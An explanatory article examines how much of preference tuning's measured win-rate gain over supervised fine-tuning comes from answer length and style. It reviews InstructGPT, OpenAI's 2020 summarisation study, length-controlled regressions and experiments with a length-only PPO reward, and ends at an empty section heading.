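# How much of preference tuning's gain over supervised tuning comes from length and style

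## What a win rate over a supervised model measures

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then adjust the model to write more answers of the kind that win. In side-by-side comparisons, judges, whether people or AI systems, usually prefer the adjusted model's answers to those of the model it started from. The adjusted model's answers also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted, and judges tend to like long, well-formatted answers. Since 2020, researchers have tried to work out how much of the measured improvement comes from length and formatting.

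### Supervised tuning and preference tuning

After pretraining, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in internet text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step, called supervised tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produces the supervised model.

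The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, from four to nine at a time. Every ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a single answer and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links that number to the contractors' choices:

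$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which equals the log odds that $y_1$ wins. Equal rewards give $y_1$ a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.85 gives it a 70% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the contractors' choices. Leaderboards apply the same formula to whole models, replacing $r$ with one strength score per model and using logistic regression to find the scores that best fit the votes.

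In the last step the supervised model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so OpenAI added a KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to the supervised one. PPO in effect maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

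where $\pi$ is the probability that the tuned model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model's probability for it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the supervised model would almost never write must earn a high reward to be worth its cost.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train on preferences without a separate reward model. The optimal model under the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses this substitution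 to train on the preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

### The judge and the win rate

To find out whether tuning helped, evaluators give the tuned model and the supervised model the same prompts, and a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better answer in each pair. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as 100 times the average, over prompts, of the judge's preference for the evaluated model. A model scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%. A win rate with no further correction is called a raw win rate. The largest InstructGPT model had a raw win rate of 73.4% against the supervised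 baseline, with OpenAI's contractors as judges.

A win rate depends on the judge as well as on the two models. Rafailov and colleagues had people and GPT-4 choose between summaries of forum posts from a supervised model and a PPO model. The supervised model won 43% of the time with human judges and 27% with GPT-4. Its win rate with GPT-4 rose to 32% when the researchers changed the instructions to ask which summary was also more concise, a change they made because GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Ties aside, PPO's win rate over the supervised model was 57% with human judges and 73% with GPT-4 under the original instructions, though the human sample was small (122 respondents).

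### Where length can enter

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred answer in a pair was the longer one. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels; 59.6% in a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the preference; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues for which a model deliberately wrote better and worse answers. The preference for longer answers is modest in all three, and some of it may be justified, since a fuller answer is often better.

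Training on the preference pairs then passes their bias toward length on to the model. A reward model gives each response a single score that doesn't separate content from length, and it will use any feature that helps predict the choices. The same is true of DPO, which trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. In practice, reward model scores correlate strongly with length.

The formula for the best solution shows how tuning can amplify a slight preference for longer answers. Suppose two answers have the same content, one is longer, and the reward model has learned WebGPT's 55.7% purely as a bonus for length. The bonus equals $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23. With $\beta = 1$, the odds that the tuned model writes the longer answer rise by a factor of 1.26. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise almost tenfold. Rafailov and colleagues tried both settings for DPO. This case is idealised,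 because real training stops short of the best solution and real pairs seldom match in content. Still, it shows why a near-even data set can produce a model that writes much longer answers.

Finally, a preference for length can affect the win rate twice if the people who label the training pairs and the people who score the results share it. The labelers teach the model to write longer answers, and the judges then favor those answers. Ouyang and colleagues also used judges who had produced none of the training data, and who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely fitted the quirks of particular contractors, but the result doesn't rule out a preference that both groups share.

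Longer answers may also win because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the main reason length predicts winning. The paper splits an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers traits that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. Asking GPT-4 for a detailed answer raised its win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. Length alone did not help. Pasting GPT-4's own answer three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%.

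The experiment gives weaker evidence that the extra information is useful. Hu and colleagues measured information mass as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and an irrelevant or false detail can be as unpredictable as a useful one. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and acted as the judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a related weakness of AI judges, which favour citations, figures and technical terms without checking that they are right. An answer can therefore look more informative than it is. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging replies to simple questions.

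### Confounder or mediator

Researchers often call length a confounder in these comparisons. The word has an exact meaning, and it usually does not fit.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the cause under study and the outcome, and that the cause does not itself influence. Here the cause is the training method, supervised tuning alone or with preference tuning added, and the outcome is the judge's vote. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In arrows, a confounder $C$ and a mediator $M$ sit like this:

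- confounder: training ← $C$ → vote
- mediator: training → $M$ → vote

Length can carry the influence of a confounder. For example, one company might do only supervised tuning and cut off its models' answers at 200 words, while another adds preference tuning and allows 1,000 words. If an evaluator compares their models, the company is a confounder because it affects both the training method and, through the word limit, the length of the answers the judge sees. The difference in limits has nothing to do with tuning, so a fair comparison of the two training methods has to remove it.

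To measure what preference tuning adds, a team tunes a copy of a supervised model on preferences and runs both models on the same prompts under the same limits. If the tuned copy writes longer answers, tuning made them longer. In the WebGPT experiment of Singhal and colleagues, average length went from 100 tokens before PPO to 230 after it. Length is then a mediator, one of the ways tuning wins votes, so holding it fixed removes part of tuning's effect. Researchers disagree about whether to do that, and they don't always distinguish mediators from confounders. Dubois and colleagues, for example, introduce the preference for longer outputs as a known confounder, but their causal model treats length as an undesirable mediator.

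Statisticians have names for the parts of an effect that passes through a mediator. The controlled direct effect, in the notation of *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), is

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E\{Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)\}$$

where $Y(1,m)$ is the outcome with the treatment and the mediator fixed at $m$, and $Y(0,m)$ is the outcome without the treatment at the same $m$. Applied to tuning, it is the change in the vote that preference tuning would bring if every answer had length $m$. The natural indirect effect, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) puts Pearl's definition, leaves the cause at its baseline and moves only the mediator to the value it would take under treatment. For tuning, this means keeping the supervised model and giving its answers the length they would have had after tuning.

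The part of the gain that comes from length is an indirect effect, but most length corrections estimate the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect only if extra words add the same value in either model's responses. They may not, because a tuned model might use an extra hundred words for useful steps where the supervised model would repeat itself.

### A 66% win rate with no gain in content

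A small calculation shows how far length alone can move the figure. Suppose that a judge who sees two equally good answers picks the longer one 70% of the time. A tuned model and its supervised starting point give equally good answers to 100 prompts, and the tuned model's answer is longer on 90 of them. The expected win rate of the tuned model is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

The preference-tuned model wins 66% of comparisons with the supervised model, though its content has not improved. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a strength lead of about 0.66.

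With this simple judge, length alone can give the tuned model a win rate of at most 70%, which it reaches if its answer is longer every time. By the same reasoning, length could explain all of InstructGPT's 73.4% only if the contractors picked the longer of two equally good answers at least 73.4% of the time. The preference for longer answers is weaker than that in all three data sets above, but those come from other judges and other tasks, and a real judge's preference may well grow with the gap in length.

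The same 66% can arise without length bias. If the judge ignores length, and the tuned model gives a clearly better answer on 32 of 100 prompts and an equally good one on the other 68, it wins the 32 and half of the rest, which makes 66. Or the longer answers might win 70% of the time because they contain a step or a warning that the user needed. The raw win rate alone doesn't show which of these happened.

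Length is the easiest trait to count and gets the most attention, but the same reasoning applies to the rest of an answer's style, which includes formatting (headers, bold text, lists, emoji), tone, and how confident the answer sounds, whether or not that confidence is justified. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined whether answers containing the phrase "rather than" were more likely to win in four preference data sets. In the two with human raters, the odds that a rater chose an answer containing the phrase were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high, after adjustment for length. This is a correlation, and answers with the phrase may differ in other ways, but it suggests that correcting for length alone will leave some style effects in place.

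The cases that follow all concern how much of a preference-tuned model's lead over the supervised model it came from would remain if both had written answers of the same length and style.

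## Length control in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gave an early estimate of how much length contributes to the gain from preference tuning. The team tuned language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the tuned models' summaries by a wide margin, but those summaries were also longer, so the team used a regression to estimate the margin at equal length. The models were very small by present standards, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Two years later, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the same steps of supervised tuning, reward modelling and PPO.

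### The task, the models and the labellers

Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), a summary of a sentence or two. Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts whose TL;DR was 24 to 48 tokens long, a narrow range chosen to limit how much length could affect quality. A model had to summarise each post in fewer than 48 tokens, roughly 35 words, as faithfully as possible for someone who would read only the summary.

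The supervised models learned to reproduce the posters' own TL;DRs. For the preference-tuned models, about 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices and ran PPO against it for a million episodes of one summary each. The KL penalty mattered because a model that optimises the reward too hard can produce nonsense. OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes a summary from one such model, a garbled string of half-words and swearing.

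A model's score is the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred its summary to the reference, the TL;DR that the Reddit poster wrote. A score of 50% means parity with the poster. The 1.3-billion-parameter preference-tuned model scored 61%, while a supervised model about ten times its size scored 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-tuned model scored 70%.

None of these figures is a win rate over the supervised model, but they can be converted into one if the Bradley-Terry formula holds. The log odds of 61% are 0.45 and those of 43% are −0.28, a difference of 0.73, so the small tuned model should win about 67% of direct comparisons with the much larger supervised one. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an open reproduction of the raw gain outside OpenAI, using the Pythia models, in which the gains again grew with model size.

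The supervised models learned only to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, while the preference-tuned models also learned from the judgments of paid labellers whose work was supervised. Some of the preference-tuned models' lead may therefore come from better data, and correcting for length would not remove that part. A fairer test would have paid the same labellers to write good summaries and trained the supervised models on those, but OpenAI did not do this because of the cost.

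### How the regression works

The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the preference-tuned models ended up writing summaries close to the length limit. Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor, arguing that any choice between brevity and coverage is partly arbitrary. By the stricter definition in the previous section, length is a mediator here, because the tuning made the summaries longer.

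Their correction is a logistic regression fitted to the labellers' comparisons. It has two inputs, the identity of the two policies that wrote the summaries (a policy is a model that generates answers, in the language of reinforcement learning) and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. One can write it as

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

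where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the value that labellers put on length. Without the last term this is the Bradley-Terry model. The logarithm makes the length term symmetric, so that swapping $A$ and $B$ only changes its sign.

The regression can separate the policies' strengths from the effect of length because, for each pair of policies, the relative length of the summaries varies from post to post. A tuned model usually writes the longer summary but sometimes writes the shorter one, and the difference in its win rate between the two cases helps to estimate $\gamma$. Setting $\ell_A = \ell_B$ in the fitted model makes the log ratio zero, and the Bradley-Terry model that remains gives the estimated win rate at equal length.

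Suppose a tuned model's summaries are 30% longer than the references (an invented figure) and $\gamma$ is 0.87. The log of the length ratio is 0.26, so length adds 0.23 to the model's log odds of winning. If the difference in strength is 0.62, the model wins 70% of comparisons at these lengths (log odds 0.85) and 65% at equal length (log odds 0.62). With this $\gamma$, doubling a summary's length would multiply its odds of winning by about 1.8.

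The fit uses a single $\gamma$, so it assumes that ten extra tokens have the same effect whichever model wrote them. A summary that covers more of the post usually needs more words, so $\gamma$ includes some of the value of the added content as well as any preference for length itself. Dubois and colleagues later based the length-controlled win rate on a similar regression, so it has the same problem.

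### What remained at equal length

At equal length, people preferred the preference-tuned models' summaries to the reference summaries about five percentage points less often. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 70% to 65%. In its blog post, OpenAI attributes a minority of the gains to length.

That drop is in the comparison with the references. Length differences explain about a third of the preference-tuned model's lead over the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters, according to the paper. The two figures are consistent only if correcting for length also raised the supervised model's score. If that score had not changed, the lead would have shrunk by five points. For five points to be a third of the lead, the full lead must have been 15 points and the supervised model's original score 55%. That is hard to believe, because the larger supervised model scored only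 43%.

The paper plots the supervised model's length-corrected score without printing the number, but it can be roughly estimated from the one-third reduction in the gap. If the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model also started near 43%, the raw gap was 27 points. Removing a third leaves 18 points, which puts the supervised model at about 47% against the tuned model's 65%. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the tuned model would have beaten its supervised counterpart about 76% of the time before the correction and about 68% after it. The tuned model's five-point drop, from 70% to 65%, therefore understates how much length contributed to the gain over supervised tuning, though about two thirds of that gain remains.

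Stiennon and colleagues also plotted summary quality against length, and the preference-tuned model outperformed the supervised baseline at every length. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on a single $\gamma$. Its weakness is that the posts for which the supervised model wrote long summaries may differ from those for which the tuned model did.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, repeated the length-controlled comparison on the same Reddit data with Google's PaLM 2 models and new raters. They tuned one model on OpenAI's human comparisons and others on a language model's preferences, then had people rank the results directly against the supervised model. Their regression uses the length ratio instead of its logarithm, and they take its prediction at a ratio of 1, where the summaries are equally long.

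| Preference data | Task | Raw win rate over supervised model | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| Human, separate experiment | Summaries | 74% | 67% |
| AI | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| AI, scores used directly as reward | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
| Human | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| AI | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |

For summarisation models tuned on human preferences, the length correction removed 12 points in one experiment and 7 in another, so the method gives only a rough estimate. The eight points inferred above for OpenAI's models fall within that range. All the preference-tuned models still outperformed the supervised one after the correction.

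The 12-point drop is surprisingly large, since the tuned summaries averaged 161 characters and the supervised ones 132, a difference of five or six words. According to the regression, that difference raised the odds of winning by a factor of about 1.7. It seems more likely that the length term also reflects something that goes with length, such as a detail of the post that the shorter summary left out, in which case 61% is too low. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured the true relation between length and preference. They suggest training the models to write summaries of similar length instead.

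### Length bias in the reward model

The 2020 study also tested the reward model for length bias. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers compared how often other people preferred the edited version with how often the reward model scored it higher. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. An appendix table gives 76.2% and 66.0% for the same comparison, so the gap is between 10 and 14 points.

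A person had judged each edit to be an improvement, so a reward model that scores the shorter version lower has usually made a mistake. The reward model's bias towards longer summaries is also larger than the labellers' own. PPO then optimised this reward model, which helps explain why the summaries grew to the length limit.

Length was still a weak predictor of the labellers' choices. On the Reddit summaries, always picking the longer of the two matched their choice about 54% to 57% of the time, depending on which models had written the summaries. As with InstructGPT, such a slight preference for length could explain the 70% score only if the preference grew with the difference in length.

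### Why most of the gain survived

The most obvious reason is the length limit. Every reference had at least 24 tokens and no model could write more than 48, so a summary could be at most twice as long as its reference. PPO more than doubled the average length of answers in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, where the limit was higher. Stiennon and colleagues never trained a model without the limit, so they did not test this explanation directly. They report suggestive evidence from applying the Reddit-trained models, without further tuning, to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

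The news summaries were not confined to such a narrow range of lengths, and labellers preferred the longer one 62.4% of the time. They even preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, in part because those sentences were longer. A linear regression of their 1-to-7 ratings on length indicated that the preference-tuned models, which wrote short summaries because they were trained on Reddit, would have scored higher had they written more. Even so, OpenAI found that its 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the human-written news references once length was controlled for. News differs from Reddit in more than the length limit, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

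The labellers are another possible explanation. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the model learned to copy. The 2020 team responded by hiring contractors it could train. Researchers ran an onboarding process, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls and tracked how often labellers agreed with them. Labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and researchers matched one another's 73% of the time, so the labellers applied the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. These figures don't measure whether training made labellers less partial to length, and the labellers still tended to pick the longer summary. Nobody repeated the study with untrained raters, so this explanation is conjecture.

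The source post may also have limited the effect of length on labellers' votes, though this is conjecture. A labeller with the post on screen can check whether an added clause is true and whether it matters, which is much harder for answers to open questions. If that helped, extra words would have won votes mainly when they added something from the post. The ratings by category are compatible with this, since the preference-tuned models' advantage over the supervised ones was largest on coverage, but longer summaries would also score well on coverage if labellers were simply swayed by length. The summaries were still far from perfectly accurate, and labellers gave the best model's summaries full marks overall only 45% of the time.

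In studies of other tasks, length accounted for more of the gain. Lee and colleagues also tested the Stanford Human Preferences data set, whose makers inferred preferences from Reddit votes instead of hiring labellers. After the length correction, neither their human-feedback nor their AI-feedback models showed a meaningful improvement over the supervised baseline. Singhal and colleagues, using an AI judge and tasks that allowed longer responses, found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of PPO's gain.

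## PPO with a reward for length alone

The summarisation studies estimated the effect of length with a regression after training. Singhal and colleagues instead replaced PPO's reward model with a formula that scores an answer only by its number of tokens, and compared the result with ordinary PPO on three tasks.

### Three tasks and a small model

Every experiment starts from a public version of Llama-7B that had already gone through supervised tuning. Meta released Llama-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, in 2023. The preference data are the three sets from the first section, which lean towards longer answers. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, and RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. RLCD replies average 45 tokens, compared with 169 for WebGPT and 236 for Stack. For each set, the team trained a reward model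 and ran PPO against it for 150 to 200 steps. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

PPO lengthened the answers on all three tasks. The average over 500 held-out prompts per task rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The evaluation stopped each answer at about 256 tokens, so nearly every tuned Stack answer must have reached the limit. Two of the three tuned Stack answers printed in the paper break off in mid-sentence.

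The printed WebGPT examples suggest what the extra tokens contain. One question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The supervised model answered with one sentence about muscle memory, while the tuned model wrote seven rambling sentences about discomfort, medical conditions and medication before settling on personal choice. Another question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The supervised model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The tuned model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other options fail. Tuning added padding in the first case and fixed a mistake in the second, a difference that can't be seen from token counts alone.

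Singhal and colleagues compared the models' outputs using AlpacaFarm, a toolkit that imitates human raters with 12 simulated annotators running on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. The annotators preferred the PPO model to the supervised one 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 63% on RLCD. These rates are lower than InstructGPT's 73.4%. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may favour longer answers, so they put more weight on the reward scores.

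### The reward gain at equal length

The reward model gave the tuned answers higher scores than the supervised ones, as it should after PPO. To find out how much of the increase came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of both models into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards inside each bucket. They call the result the non-length reward gain, or NRG:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

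The index $b$ runs over the buckets, $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models in bucket $b$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in that bucket. Dividing NRG by the total gain in reward gives the share of the gain that doesn't depend on a move to longer buckets.

In an example with only two length buckets, short answers always earn a reward of 0 and long ones a reward of 1. Tuning raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, so the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a total gain of 0.6. The two models score the same within each bucket, so NRG is 0 and the whole gain comes from the shift towards long answers. If the tuned model's answers also scored 0.1 higher than the supervised model's in both buckets, the average after tuning would be 0.9, the total gain 0.7, NRG 0.1, and the non-length share about 14%.

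The shares differed widely between the tasks. The three reward models have different scales, so the gains in the first two rows can't be compared across columns.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

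The last row is included because the method can compare the two models only in length buckets where both wrote answers, and on WebGPT and Stack the lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped. The 2% for WebGPT therefore rests on a small and probably unusual set of answers. To get more overlap, the team raised the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12, which held the tuned model closer to the supervised one. WebGPT answers then averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, and the non-length share rose to 15%. The 15% is more reliable, but it describes weaker tuning, since the total reward gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. On Stack the stronger penalty barely shortened the answers (250 tokens), so the comparison there still rests on little overlap.

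Stack had the largest share of gain not due to length, probably because its supervised answers were already close to the length limit. Traits other than length may also matter more for its technical questions.

NRG has two further limits. It divides up the reward model's scores, which are a poor guide to quality if the reward model favours longer answers. Like the regression in OpenAI's summarisation study, it also counts useful content as length gain when that content makes an answer longer. The non-length share is thus better read as a lower bound on what tuning did besides lengthen answers, at least as measured by the reward model.

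### Replacing the reward model with a token count

A test of the win rate itself needed another experiment. The length-only reward of Singhal and colleagues is

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $\text{len}(y)$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $L$ is a target length, set at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at 1 when the answer hits the target and falls off evenly on both sides. With the WebGPT target, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64, one of 156 earns 1, and one of 230 earns 0.53. The prompt doesn't enter the formula at all, so 156 tokens of gibberish earn full marks. The KL penalty alone keeps the model from producing them.

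The team added two comparisons. In one, they ran PPO with the length-only reward but without the KL penalty. In the other, they drew eight answers per prompt from the supervised model, with no further training, and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate over the supervised model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
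| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Length-only PPO came within two points of the learned reward's win rate on all three tasks. With 500 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about four points either way, so these results don't show which reward was better on any task. The share of the gain that the length reward reproduced is just as uncertain. On WebGPT it is six points out of eight, but the true share could be well below that or above 100%. Equal win rates over the supervised model also don't mean that the two tuned models write equally good answers, because they could beat it on different prompts and for different reasons. Comparing them directly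 would have been a better test of that.

### Did length win the votes?

The table supports the claim that, in these three settings, a reward for length was enough to produce the gain that the simulated judges measured. Later papers often state the result more strongly. Zamaraeva and colleagues, for example, cite it for the claim that much of the measured gain from preference tuning is attributable to length. Three of the table's rows also give evidence on the separate question of whether the judges were voting for length.

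If judges simply preferred longer answers, picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model should have worked well, because it adds length without any training. On Stack it did, gaining seven points to ordinary PPO's eight. On RLCD it gained two points to PPO's 13, and on WebGPT it did slightly worse than the supervised model. Length-only PPO beat it on both of those tasks with shorter answers, 118 tokens against 141 and 98 against 117. In the WebGPT column, win rate and length are only weakly related, and in the RLCD column the two longest sets of answers did worst among the tuned and selected ones. Singhal and colleagues note that training on length must have changed something besides length.

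This is odd, because in theory a reward for length alone should change only how often the model writes answers of each length. The formula for the best solution, given in the first section, multiplies the supervised model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Two answers of the same length earn the same $R^*$, so the ideal length-only model keeps their relative odds unchanged. Real training evidently stopped short of this ideal. With $\beta = 0.04$ and the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, the ideal model would multiply the odds of a 156-token answer over a 100-token one by nearly 8,000, and its average length should be close to the target. The trained model averaged 118. On RLCD it averaged 98 against a target of 120. It reached the target only on Stack, which was also the only task where it matched the longest-of-eight baseline. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, but the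 pattern is consistent with a partly trained model picking up other habits as it learns to write longer answers.

The authors suspect that those habits come from the KL penalty. Repetition and rambling are improbable under the supervised model, so the penalty discourages them, and adding description lengthens an answer with the least penalty. The results without the penalty fit this explanation. Answers grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, while win rates fell to 53% and 51%, neither reliably different from 50%. Hu and colleagues likewise found that repeating an answer three times gained nothing.

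The longest-of-eight baseline may also be a poor stand-in for length. The answers were sampled with a good deal of randomness, so the longest of eight may often be an incoherent one. It would have been fairer to ask the supervised model for a more detailed answer, or to pick the sample closest in length to the answers from length-only PPO. The paper tried neither, so some of the eight-point difference on WebGPT may come from bad samples in the baseline.

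A weak gain is also easier to match than a strong one. Ordinary PPO won only 58% to 63% of comparisons here, with a small model, light training and reward models that often disagreed with the raters. A reward for length alone that matches this gain might still fall well short of the gain in a system like InstructGPT, which the experiment did not test.

Measured by length-only PPO, the share of the gain that comes from length would be three quarters on WebGPT and all of it on Stack and RLCD. The longest-of-eight baseline would give zero on WebGPT, nearly all on Stack and about 15% on RLCD, so the two estimates are close only on Stack. In the terms of the first section, length-only PPO changes the cause, with all its side effects, while the baseline tries to change only the mediator. The baseline is therefore a closer match to the indirect effect, though a crude one.

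### Length in the reward models

Singhal and colleagues traced the habit of writing longer answers to the reward models. They took sets of eight answers to the same prompt and computed the correlation between an answer's length and its reward. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. On WebGPT, length alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in reward among answers to the same question.

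The preference data are much less skewed towards longer answers than that. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the raters 61.5% of the time, against 55.7% for always picking the longer answer, so it learned little beyond that rule. The reward model reached 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, well above the rule. A larger reward model, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, was only slightly more accurate.

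To see how a slight preference for longer answers in the data becomes a strong correlation between reward and length, the team followed each training pair over several passes through the data and measured how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model learned almost nothing from them. The pairs with large positive margins were mainly those in which the raters had preferred the longer answer. Where the model scored the rejected answer well above the preferred one, the raters had usually preferred the shorter answer. Most of the pairs were apparently too hard for the model to learn from, and length was the easiest pattern it could find.

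An obvious remedy is to balance the data. For each difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, the team threw out pairs until the longer answer was preferred exactly as often as the shorter one. The results differed by task:

- On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared (−0.13), and so did most of the accuracy, which fell to 52.6%. The paper reports no PPO result for this reward model.
- On Stack the correlation also disappeared (−0.09), and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. PPO with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's 203. The simulated judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.
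- On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing, and the new model won only 44% against ordinary PPO.

The Stack result is the best evidence in the paper that preference tuning can teach something other than length. PPO with a less accurate reward model beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time, and ordinary PPO beat the supervised model 58% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the model trained with the less accurate reward model would beat the supervised model about 65% of the time, with answers a quarter shorter. Some of this may come from the length limit, since almost all of ordinary PPO's Stack answers hit it and judges may have preferred answers that ended properly. Even so, the less accurate reward model produced the better model, which suggests that accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to how good the trained model will be.

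The team also changed the data without altering its lengths, by adding pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question counted as better than a preferred answer to a different question. The reward model therefore had to take the prompt into account. The correlation between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and the reward model's accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On Stack, the tuned model beat ordinary PPO 58% of the time, though its answers were as long as before. It won 49% of the time on WebGPT, with answers of 139 tokens, and 44% of the time on RLCD.

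Changes to PPO itself had less effect. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 49% of the time, so the extra 100 or so tokens had added nothing these judges could detect. On the other two tasks, the same change lost votes. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack and worked only on RLCD, where the answers shrank to 72 tokens and won 44% of the votes. No change to PPO brought the answers back to the supervised model's length.

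In the appendix, DPO also lengthened answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. PPO did not lengthen answers when it used a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data. That model's scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), since refusals are often both short and harmless. The push towards length therefore comes from the preferences of helpfulness raters and from what a weak reward model learns from their choices, not from PPO itself.

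### Larger models and newer reward models

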